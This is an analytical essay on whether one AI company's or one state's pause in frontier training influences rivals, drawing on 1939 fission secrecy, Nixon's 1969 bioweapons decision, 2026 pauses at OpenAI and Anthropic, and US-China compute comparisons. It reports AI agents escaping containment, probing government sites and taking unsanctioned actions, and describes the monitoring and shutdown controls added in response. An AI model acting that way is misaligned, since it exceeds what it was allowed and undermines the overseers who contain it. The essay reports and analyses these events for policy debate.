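Early in 1939, some physicists tried to withhold evidence that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Two chemists in Berlin had recently published the discovery that uranium atoms can split. If a splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, the resulting chain reaction could make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues to keep their results on this question secret. Several physicists in the United States and Britain were willing. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, since news of related American work had already reached the press. The team published its estimate of the number of neutrons in April. Within days, scientists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to the German authorities about uranium, and the Americans gave up on secrecy and published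 too.

A second attempt to withhold fission research, in 1940, went better because the war had changed people's minds. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, arranged for journals to send him papers on fission and hold back the sensitive ones. Enrico Fermi had separately agreed not to publish his finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it a good material for a reactor. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg tested graphite that contained impurities and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. The German project kept relying on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a single plant in Norway. On the traditional account, the Germans didn't notice Bothe's mistake because Fermi hadn't published his result.

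Historians doubt that it made so much difference. Mark Walker, who wrote the standard history of the German project, points out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the problem to impurities and told the army. The army thought purifying enough graphite would cost too much. In early 1942 it also decided nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, so it never paid for the huge factories a bomb required. American secrecy didn't keep every idea from the Germans either. In 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton withheld a paper suggesting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new explosive element, but Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reached much the same idea in Berlin that summer.

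In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, looked through foreign journals for reactions to one of his discoveries and found that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, whose spies in Britain had already reported as much.

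## Would one leading company's pause change what the others do?

A pause is a temporary stop to some or all training of more capable models. A company that announces one wants its rivals to notice and hopes they will stop too, whereas the American physicists who stopped publishing hoped nobody would notice. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training for weeks, and the heads of four leading developers said they wanted a slower pace. These events give some evidence on whether one company's restraint affects the others, though less than they first seem to.

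### Why Anthropic argues against pausing alone

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark consider what would happen if an AI system could design its own successor without human help. They conclude that slowing development would probably be good if anyone could do it effectively, but they expect little from one company stopping by itself. Anthropic could do that at once, they write, but "it would change who the front-runner is" and would not start the wider deliberation that they think is missing. If the least cautious developers used the time to catch up, everyone could be less safe. They write that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier did the same and it could verify that they had.

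Whether a pause changes which company is ahead depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose company A will finish a more capable model in week 20 and its closest rival, company B, will finish one in week 26.

| A's pause | B's response | First model arrives | Delay | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Week 20 | None | A |
| 4 weeks | None | Week 24 | 4 weeks | A |
| 12 weeks | None | Week 26 | 6 weeks | B |
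| 12 weeks | Pauses for 4 weeks | Week 30 | 10 weeks | B |

Company A is still ahead of company B after a four-week pause, but by less. A 12-week pause puts B ahead, as Anthropic predicts, and delays the first model by only six weeks. Any further effect depends on how B responds.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks that dates from 2023, used to promise more. An earlier version set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one required, and had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced it on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic abandoned several commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

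Anthropic argues in its new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused to add safety measures and others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would no longer be able to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that the new policy commits Anthropic to matching its rivals' safety efforts but constrains it much less than before.

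The policy still allows for Anthropic to hold back alone in some cases. Version 3.0 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, both have an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to one reader's account of the appendix on an AI safety forum, if Anthropic has a lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, it must delay until it can make that argument or the lead runs out. In the example, A would have to accept the four-week pause but not the 12-week one. The delay can last no longer than the lead, and in April OpenAI was perhaps a few weeks behind Anthropic at hacking.

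Anthropic had a second reason for the change, unrelated to rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Any company that judges its own models faces this problem, although OpenAI has since provided a partial counterexample. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed its new model, Astra, in the "Critical" category for hacking. The company had never used that category before, and doing so obliged it to add stronger safeguards. But it did this after a widely reported security failure, when keeping quiet would have been harder to defend.

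Some observers doubt Anthropic's motives for preferring a pause by all developers. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that days before the June essay, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A company near the front loses little if everyone slows down together, because it keeps its position. But that would be true even if Anthropic were sincere, so the timing of the filing is weak evidence about its motives.

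### The case for going first

People who want Anthropic to pause alone have mostly made their case in essays on AI safety forums. They usually accept Anthropic's claim that a rival might take the lead, but they dispute its claim that a lone pause would start no wider deliberation. They mainly argue that an act that requires sacrifice is more believable than a statement.

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company has discovered something very dangerous in its models. If it has, she expects it to publish a worried essay 90 per cent of the time. If it hasn't, she still expects one 60 per cent of the time, because worried essays bring publicity. By Bayes' rule, reading the essay raises her estimate to only 27 per cent:

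(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27.

Stopping training is stronger evidence of danger than a less expensive step, because the more a step costs, the less likely a company is to take it for publicity. If an observer puts the chance of real danger at 20 per cent, and expects a company to pause half the time when the danger is real and 5 per cent of the time when it isn't, a pause raises her estimate to 71 per cent.

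Anthropic's decision not to sell Mythos Preview to the public is a small precedent. Afterwards, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. Supporters of a pause attribute much of the political reaction to Anthropic's willingness to give up revenue, but the model's hacking ability might have alarmed officials just as much if Anthropic had put it on sale.

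One proposal is for Anthropic to stop making its models more capable for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders check that it has stopped, and ask the other companies to join. Its supporters expect this to put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because their heads, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, have both said, in effect, that they would stop if the others did.

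Such statements are less useful to a company that pauses alone than they seem. If four companies would each stop once the other three had, and one of them stops, each of the remaining three still has two rivals running, so none is committed to stopping. The pause does remove one excuse for continuing, and it makes it easier to ask the other companies exactly what they meant. But it leads to further pauses only if at least one of them would stop before all of its rivals had.

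Supporters also argue that rivals can't gain much in three months, which was probably truer a few years ago. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete now doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months. If A's best model can do a 12-hour task when A pauses, a rival that was level with A could have a model that does a 20-hour task by the time A resumes. Whether A can recover depends partly on whether its customers wait.

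Critics of the proposal think a company could announce such a pause only once, and that other companies very probably wouldn't follow. They also reject a comparison with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which some people thought had helped the company's business in the end. A company can keep improving its product after refusing one customer, but not during a pause.

The supporters reply that who leads matters less than Anthropic thinks. If advanced AI is easy to make safe, the new leader will manage it, since it doesn't want to lose control of its own system either. If it is extremely hard, Anthropic will fail too. This argument leaves out the middle case, where only a careful developer would succeed. Anthropic's argument for staying in the race depends on that case being fairly likely, and neither side has much evidence about how likely it is.

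A more drastic proposal is for a frontier developer to close for good and announce that it can't make its product safe. The proposer argues that governments would find it hard to ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closing for that reason. One objection is that only a company like OpenAI or Anthropic could send this message, because most people would assume a smaller developer had run out of money. Another is that the world would lose the company's safety research. The proposer replies that the company could instead spend everything it has on safety research and on bringing rivals together. This seems better than closing at once, although without new revenue the company would soon struggle to pay for computing.

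The most useful criticism came from readers of a mock news report, posted around April Fools' Day 2026, in which Anthropic halted its training runs and said only that its safety techniques were "not yet adequate". In the story, technology shares fell by $800 billion and five countries quickly issued a joint statement. Several readers found the politics implausible because the company had given nobody a reason to be afraid. One remarked that a pause has failed if reporters covering it write that the glaring question is why it happened.

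I think that reader is right about what the signalling argument leaves out. The minister can conclude from a pause that the company is worried and still not know whether she should be, or what to do about it. Another commenter described how a competent pause might go. The company would first try every fix it had, then ask outside evaluators to confirm that the fixes had failed, show rivals the evidence that their own models probably had the same fault, and go to legislators with a draft law. Rivals and legislators would be persuaded mostly by the evidence, and the pause would show them that the company believed it.

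### OpenAI stops training twice

Nobody carried out that plan in 2026, but OpenAI stopped some of its training twice after its agents got out of the systems meant to contain them. The company's first account is *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. In July it halted research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided job by job which could restart. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published the post.

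OpenAI's second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that it covered training, evaluation and tool-based use of the company's most capable models. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI develops.

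| | Summer | 20 September to 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI halted | Riskier research jobs; two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release; its largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models |
| What it said about the cost | "Great cost and delays to frontier research" | "A real competitive cost" |
| What it changed | Stronger isolation of research jobs; much wider monitoring; more evidence of alignment during training | New barriers to the internet in two independent layers |

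OpenAI has not said how much it lost from either stop, but it has estimated one of the lasting effects. Its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored, though the share varies a lot between jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the company won't pass the cost on to customers. Suppose OpenAI has 120 computers for jobs that need monitoring. It can now use only 100 of them for the jobs themselves, a sixth fewer than before. Over a year, that is like stopping those jobs for two months. If computing limits those jobs, the monitoring could slow OpenAI's research more than the two-week pause and the September stop combined.

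OpenAI also became much quicker at stopping its own models. Monitors noticed the September problem within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to halt the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. A central system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection, monitors all their output and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* calls this approach defence in depth.

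These are useful changes, and OpenAI made them without waiting for anyone else to stop. But pausing to repair containment is different from pausing to influence rivals, and the timing of the publicity reflects this. Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) shows that people outside the company knew by 10 August that it had halted some "internal activities", but OpenAI described the two-week pause only on 18 August, when it was over. It announced the September pause about halfway through. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart more than three weeks after the date OpenAI gives for it. A rival that wanted to join either pause would have had very little time to do so.

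### What Anthropic did in August

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first public response, on 14 August, was that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic might now release models on different timetables, just as both prepared to sell shares to the public.

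About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July. If the pause had already lasted several weeks by the end of August, it probably began before OpenAI described its own on the 18th, so Anthropic is unlikely to have stopped because OpenAI did. OpenAI's announcement might have made it easier for Anthropic to admit to a pause, since another company had already done so.

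The overlap also makes it harder to judge how far a company falls behind when it pauses alone. OpenAI's two-week pause and its September stop together lasted less than four weeks, and it still had one of the strongest public models in November. That fits the claim that a short pause risks little. But one of its main rivals had also lost several weeks, so this doesn't show how far behind OpenAI would have fallen if everyone else had kept going.

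### Agreement in nine hours

By 11 September Altman had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately running frontier AI development below its maximum speed without stopping it. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the call within nine hours.

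Until 12 September, each of the four companies could give the others' speed as a reason for its own. After that, none could easily claim that the other three wanted to go faster. It took one essay and an afternoon to bring about this situation, which is the kind Parfit had in mind when he said that people should ask what they ought to do together.

However, the agreement was fairly modest. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing doesn't mean stopping. A company could adopt all three and still train its next model as fast as before, unless an auditor found something that delayed it.

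David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. The challenge was fair because, if Amodei and the others believed what they had said, each company could at least have paused for less time than its lead, as in the earlier example. They had two serious answers: competition law may restrict what rivals can agree to, and Chinese developers had not joined. Neither explains why a company couldn't pause for a week or two by itself.

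The companies did offer some steps that need no new law. Amodei discussed voluntary measures in his follow-up essay, including his request that new recruits explain their choice to the companies they turned down. OpenAI has promised to develop voluntary standards with other frontier developers "with or without government support". These steps would let companies influence one another through hiring or shared rules without any of them having to stop first.

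### What the companies did next

Agreeing with an essay takes little effort, so a better test is whether anyone trained more slowly afterwards. OpenAI's second stop began eight days after Altman's endorsement, but the cause was a new incident at OpenAI. During that stop, OpenAI published a paper on safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule could slow training if companies applied it strictly, but OpenAI described a full safety case as something to aim for.

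Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had moved resources towards safety. This was almost four weeks before Amodei's essay, so the essay can't have caused the move. The limits OpenAI has adopted since then cover where it trains its models and who is watching, but not how fast the models may improve. None of the four companies appears to have announced a ceiling on the computing it will use for training, or a minimum time between models.

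OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after describing its summer pause, and GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after its chief executive called for a slower pace.

These launches are weak evidence of whether anyone meant it. A company can release a model that it finished training before it slowed down, or keep publishing modest improvements while it postpones a much larger training run, as OpenAI was doing in August. A model released in November might have come out in October if the company had taken fewer precautions. To tell whether pacing had any effect, outsiders would need to know how quickly the companies' best internal models were improving before and after September.

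According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI has proposed that developers track how capable their models are using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own scores. If the other developers published dated scores on the same text, anyone could check whether progress had slowed at one company and then at the rest.

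### Why it is hard to say who influenced whom

If two shops on the same street close early on the same afternoon, one owner may have copied the other, or both may have closed because of heavy snow. Similarly, all the leading AI companies were under shared pressure in the summer of 2026, so similar decisions at that time don't by themselves show that one company influenced another.

| 2026 | Event |
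|---|---|
| July | OpenAI has its first serious incident and halts some research |
| July | More than 1,000 employees of AI companies sign a petition for a slower pace |
| Late July | Anthropic reports two incidents, after which it pauses some training for several weeks |
| Early August | Meta discloses an incident; US legislators are pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes its summer pause |
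| About 1 September | Anthropic discloses its own pause |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing and three other company heads agree |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops training again after a new incident |

The incidents were similar as well as close together. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had seen behaviour similar to OpenAI's in their own tests, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. Researchers at any of these companies had good reason to want a pause even without hearing that another company had paused. So did managers who expected questions from Congress or were about to show their accounts to investors.

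OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to slow down. Siddiqui reports that Astra was so popular that the company ran short of computing power and had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company in that position benefits from moving machines from training to serving customers. There is no evidence that the shortage influenced either pause, but an outsider who saw only that OpenAI had slowed down couldn't rule it out.

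A clearer test would be a company that stopped training after a rival did, despite having had no incident of its own and facing little pressure from politicians. No company seems to have done this. Without such a case, dated internal documents could show whether managers at one company discussed the other's pause before deciding on their own. A lawsuit or congressional inquiry might make those documents public. Until then, the order of the public announcements is weak evidence, because both companies announced their pauses late.

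One company's influence on the others is easiest to see in what they said. Three rivals would hardly have called for pacing within the same nine hours if Amodei hadn't published his essay, although Altman had already raised a joint pause with his staff and might have said something similar within weeks. There is much less reason to think that one company's pause caused another's. I give some weight to the fact that Anthropic, which had argued carefully against pausing alone, paused some of its training when its own models frightened it, evidently without needing to see its rivals stop first.

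OpenAI's pauses may have had a slower effect by changing what the company asks of other developers. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and prove that their safeguards are adequate before each increase. They cited the competitive disadvantage from the September stop as a reason for shared rules that would keep cautious companies from falling behind. A company that has lost ground by pausing has a motive to make its rivals pause too, and OpenAI has the money and contacts to press for it. But Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the statement containing the proposal, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter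 AI".

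## Can one state hold back without being overtaken?

No Chinese developer joined the four company heads who called for pacing in September 2026. This is the basis of the national version of the replaceability objection, which is that if American companies slow down, China will overtake the United States, and the world will get the same dangerous systems from a government Americans trust less.

Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a *Washington Post* column, adds that a country that falls behind in AI might never catch up, because better AI helps to build better AI. When the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles during the Cold War, by contrast, the United States could build more missiles. Thiessen takes this argument from Chris Brose, the president of the weapons company Anduril.

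If a lead in AI reinforced itself so strongly, the American lead should already be growing. But open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, have lagged by about the same amount overall for more than a year. The effect may be too recent to see, or copying may cancel it out. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

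Amodei accepts most of the national objection. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the claim that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct". He proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on limits that slow them down only as far as their lead over China allows, while export controls on chips protect that lead.

The American lead over China leaves little time for slowing down. Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the lead at six to nine months, so even using all of it would give the United States less than a year. Getting the time Amodei describes would therefore require export controls to lengthen the lead, or China to slow down too.

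President Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports him saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China "by a lot" and he intended it to stay ahead. But a country with a large lead is best placed to slow down without being overtaken.

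### Nine times the computers

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes that pacing AI development would make AI safer and concludes that the United States could probably do it without losing its advantage over China. He argues that computing power matters more than a research lead of a few months, and that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He proposes capping the computing power that companies use for research while they continue to deploy AI, so that their computers would stay in use.

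His first calculation concerns the speed of research. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. That doesn't make its research 3.5 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that it would be about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable models, which is close to the square root of 3.5. Using the square root as a rule gives the American developer these choices:

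| Share of its computing it keeps on research | Computing relative to the Chinese developer | Speed of research relative to the Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 57 per cent | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 29 per cent | Equal | Equal |

So the American developer could match its rival with less than a third of its own computers and use the rest for safety, security or customers. Or it could spend twice as much as its rival on research and still extend its lead.

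The second calculation compares how much AI each country can deploy. In it, China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9. If China spends half a unit on research and American developers match that, China has 0.5 units left for deployment and the United States has 8.5, 17 times as much. Parrack writes that even nine times as many AI workers would be enough to set several defenders against every Chinese attacker.

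Other estimates of the ratio vary. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the United States about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) implies a little over six to one, Wang says seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. The conclusion doesn't depend much on which estimate is correct. Even at five to one, the United States would have nine times as much computing power as China left for deployment.

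Parrack also argues that pacing might not slow a developer down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier developer might avoid such delays. That is possible, but OpenAI might have avoided some of them by containing its agents better, without doing less research.

### Where the calculation could fail

China might pool its developers' computers. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals of computing power matter less than whether China can give one developer enough to match the leading American ones. It judged that China had enough chips for a training cluster like xAI's in Memphis, which then had about 100,000, and possibly for clusters several times larger. On Parrack's figures, four Chinese developers of equal size that shared their computers would have slightly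 more computing power than one leading American developer. Beijing could order them to share, whereas American developers are commercial rivals, and competition law may limit how far they can cooperate. But CSIS expects pooling to work less well over time, since a single frontier model may need millions of chips by 2030.

A strict cap would also remove most of the advantage. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of an American developer that cuts the share of its computing spent on making models more capable from 64 to 19 per cent, leaving it with 30 per cent of its former research computing. If its Chinese counterpart also started at 64 per cent and cut nothing, the American developer's advantage in research computing would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.04 times. It would keep any lead it already had, but that lead would stop growing.

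Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over. So a state might slow down without being overtaken by China and still develop AI too fast to be safe.

Theft could suddenly erase the research lead. Parrack himself calls the lead illusory if China can steal a model's parameters or copy American methods, and he wants developers to use the time gained by pacing to improve their security. Theft would weaken his argument about computing less than an argument based on having the best model, because a thief still needs computers to run a stolen model. China could run only a ninth as many copies. This limit is reassuring about large numbers of AI workers, but much less so about a cyberattack or a biological weapon, for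 which a few copies might be enough.

China's dependence on American work makes it safer for the United States to slow AI development, because Chinese developers would slow down too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They argue for estimating how far behind China would be if the United States slowed down.

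The size of this effect matters a lot. Suppose the United States is 12 improvements ahead and both countries make two a month, and then American developers slow to one.

- If China carries on at two a month, it draws level after 12 months.
- If half of China's progress comes from American models, and that half slows as much as American progress does, China makes 1.5 improvements a month and draws level after 24 months.

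Copying can also help a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it, so China would have to rely on its own research to get ahead. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of its progress depends on American work, and *America First*, which makes the same argument about foreign open models, is openly speculative.

Parrack's ratio also has to last as long as the pacing does. If it halved every year, it would fall from nine to one to about one to one in three years. For now it seems more likely to grow. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites a forecast that the chips Huawei makes will provide 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer trying to replace TSMC, gets fewer working chips from each wafer and can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. CNAS (2025), another think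 tank, expected the gap in capability to widen as export controls took effect, and Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. But these forecasts depend on the United States enforcing its controls, and China has got round some of them by smuggling chips and renting computers abroad. A cap on research could also lead American companies to buy fewer chips, unless their customers want the spare capacity.

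### What China has said about slowing down

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment attributes this partly to fierce opposition to anything that looks like an American attempt to hold back China's economy. He thinks the position may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Those companies have done little to suggest they want to slow down. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3, but that delayed only the release, not the research.

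President Xi has sounded more cautious than Trump. During his visit to Washington in late September, he said that AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged both governments to use their AI talks to discuss a slower pace.

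The two countries agreed to something much smaller, a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they will speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". None of these accounts mentions a limit on how fast either country may develop AI.

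The channel could still be useful. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the break-in wasn't an attack. Reports of real incidents might also give Chinese officials the evidence that Singer thinks could change their minds. But a government could report every incident and still keep training at full speed.

### Threatening to slow China down

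Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it had to.

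*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), an article in *Lawfare*, recommends relying more on pressure. It argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to hold back China's AI development ("throttling") to get a deal that binds both sides. The obvious way to do this is to limit trade in chips and the machines that make them.

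Invented scores for how much the Chinese government would like each outcome show why the proposal needs both the threat and the fair terms.

| China's choice | Without a threat | With a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a deal and keep developing | 6 | 3 |
| Accept equal limits | 4 | 4 |
| Accept permanent second place | 2 | 2 |

Without a threat, China does best by refusing any deal. With a threat, it would rather accept equal limits than refuse, but it would still rather refuse than accept permanent second place.

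The threat works only if accepting the deal would avoid it. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and Amodei wants it to pursue talks while "holding the line on export controls". If those controls will stay whatever China does, they give China no reason to sign. American negotiators would have to threaten tighter controls or offer to relax the existing ones, and relaxing them would reduce the advantage in computing that Parrack relies on.

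Anthropic has argued that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States defends its lead in computing. A lead makes a threat more believable. But Anthropic also describes the result as a future in which democracies set the rules for AI, and if Salib and Goldstein are right about second place, China won't agree to that. A threat could also confirm China's suspicion that pacing is a way to contain it, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. Lifland's early pause carries less risk of either reaction, though it gives up some of the lead before China has promised anything.

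### The weapon Nixon gave up

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. It would destroy its stockpile and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. The Army had been developing these weapons since the Second World War and had prepared anthrax, tularaemia and several other diseases for use. In February 1970 Nixon extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

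He had political reasons to act. An Army nerve gas test had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah the year before, and critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Giving up germ weapons was a popular gesture that let him keep using both.

Nixon could act alone for military reasons. Germs take days to make people ill, they depend on the weather, and they can spread back to the country that released them. Commanders had little use for such a weapon, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would respond with nuclear weapons if anybody used germs against the country.

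The weapons were also cheap, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House, argued that by developing them the United States was showing poorer countries how to threaten it. His argument reverses the usual replaceability objection, since it implies that the leader's own programme made others more likely to follow.

Nixon's decision helped to break a deadlock. Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, but the Soviet Union insisted on banning chemical weapons at the same time. It dropped that demand in March 1971, and that August the Soviet Union and the United States submitted identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, opened for signature in April 1972. Britain's proposal might have led to a treaty eventually, but negotiations would have been harder while the United States was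 still making the weapons.

The convention had no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, which secretly developed weapons while posing as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The whole Soviet programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on smallpox, plague and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Scientists later defected and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

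American restraint probably didn't cause this expansion, because the Soviet programme dated from the 1920s and its scientists wanted to exploit new advances in genetics. But some Soviet officials apparently never believed that the Americans had stopped. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has suggested that US intelligence strengthened their suspicion by using double agents to pass Moscow false reports of a secret programme. Nobody could inspect American laboratories, so Soviet officials had no good way to check.

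### What the 1969 decision suggests about AI

The Soviet Union overtook the United States in biological weapons, but the United States lost very little, because it had barely wanted the weapons it gave up and kept another that served the same purpose. So a state can let a rival overtake it without losing much if what it gives up has little value or a good substitute.

Most people who oppose pacing think AI is very valuable and has no substitute. Parrack in effect argues that it does have one, because a country with far more computers could make up for a smaller lead in research. His proposal also gives up less than Nixon did when he renounced germ weapons, since the United States would keep its models and continue to improve them. But American nuclear weapons could deter a germ attack however good the Soviet germs became, whereas nine times as many AI workers might not make up for their being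 much less capable, as Thiessen fears.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which more than 180 countries have joined, created a norm that influenced even a government breaking it. The Soviet government went to great trouble to hide its weapons programme rather than defend it openly. The norm may also have led some countries to decide against biological weapons, though it is hard to know how many would have built them otherwise. A norm against racing to build superintelligence might have a similar effect. But governments rarely boast about germ weapons, whereas companies and governments compete publicly to have the best AI, and customers pay for it.

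AI development might be easier to detect than germ weapons work. A small building can hide a germ laboratory, but a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, so another country can usually find it. It is much harder to tell from outside whether its computers are training a new model or serving customers. Leicht and Singer say the science of verifying claims about this is still in its infancy. A pacing agreement without reliable inspection would have the same weakness as the 1972 convention, and a cheat would gain more from exploiting it.

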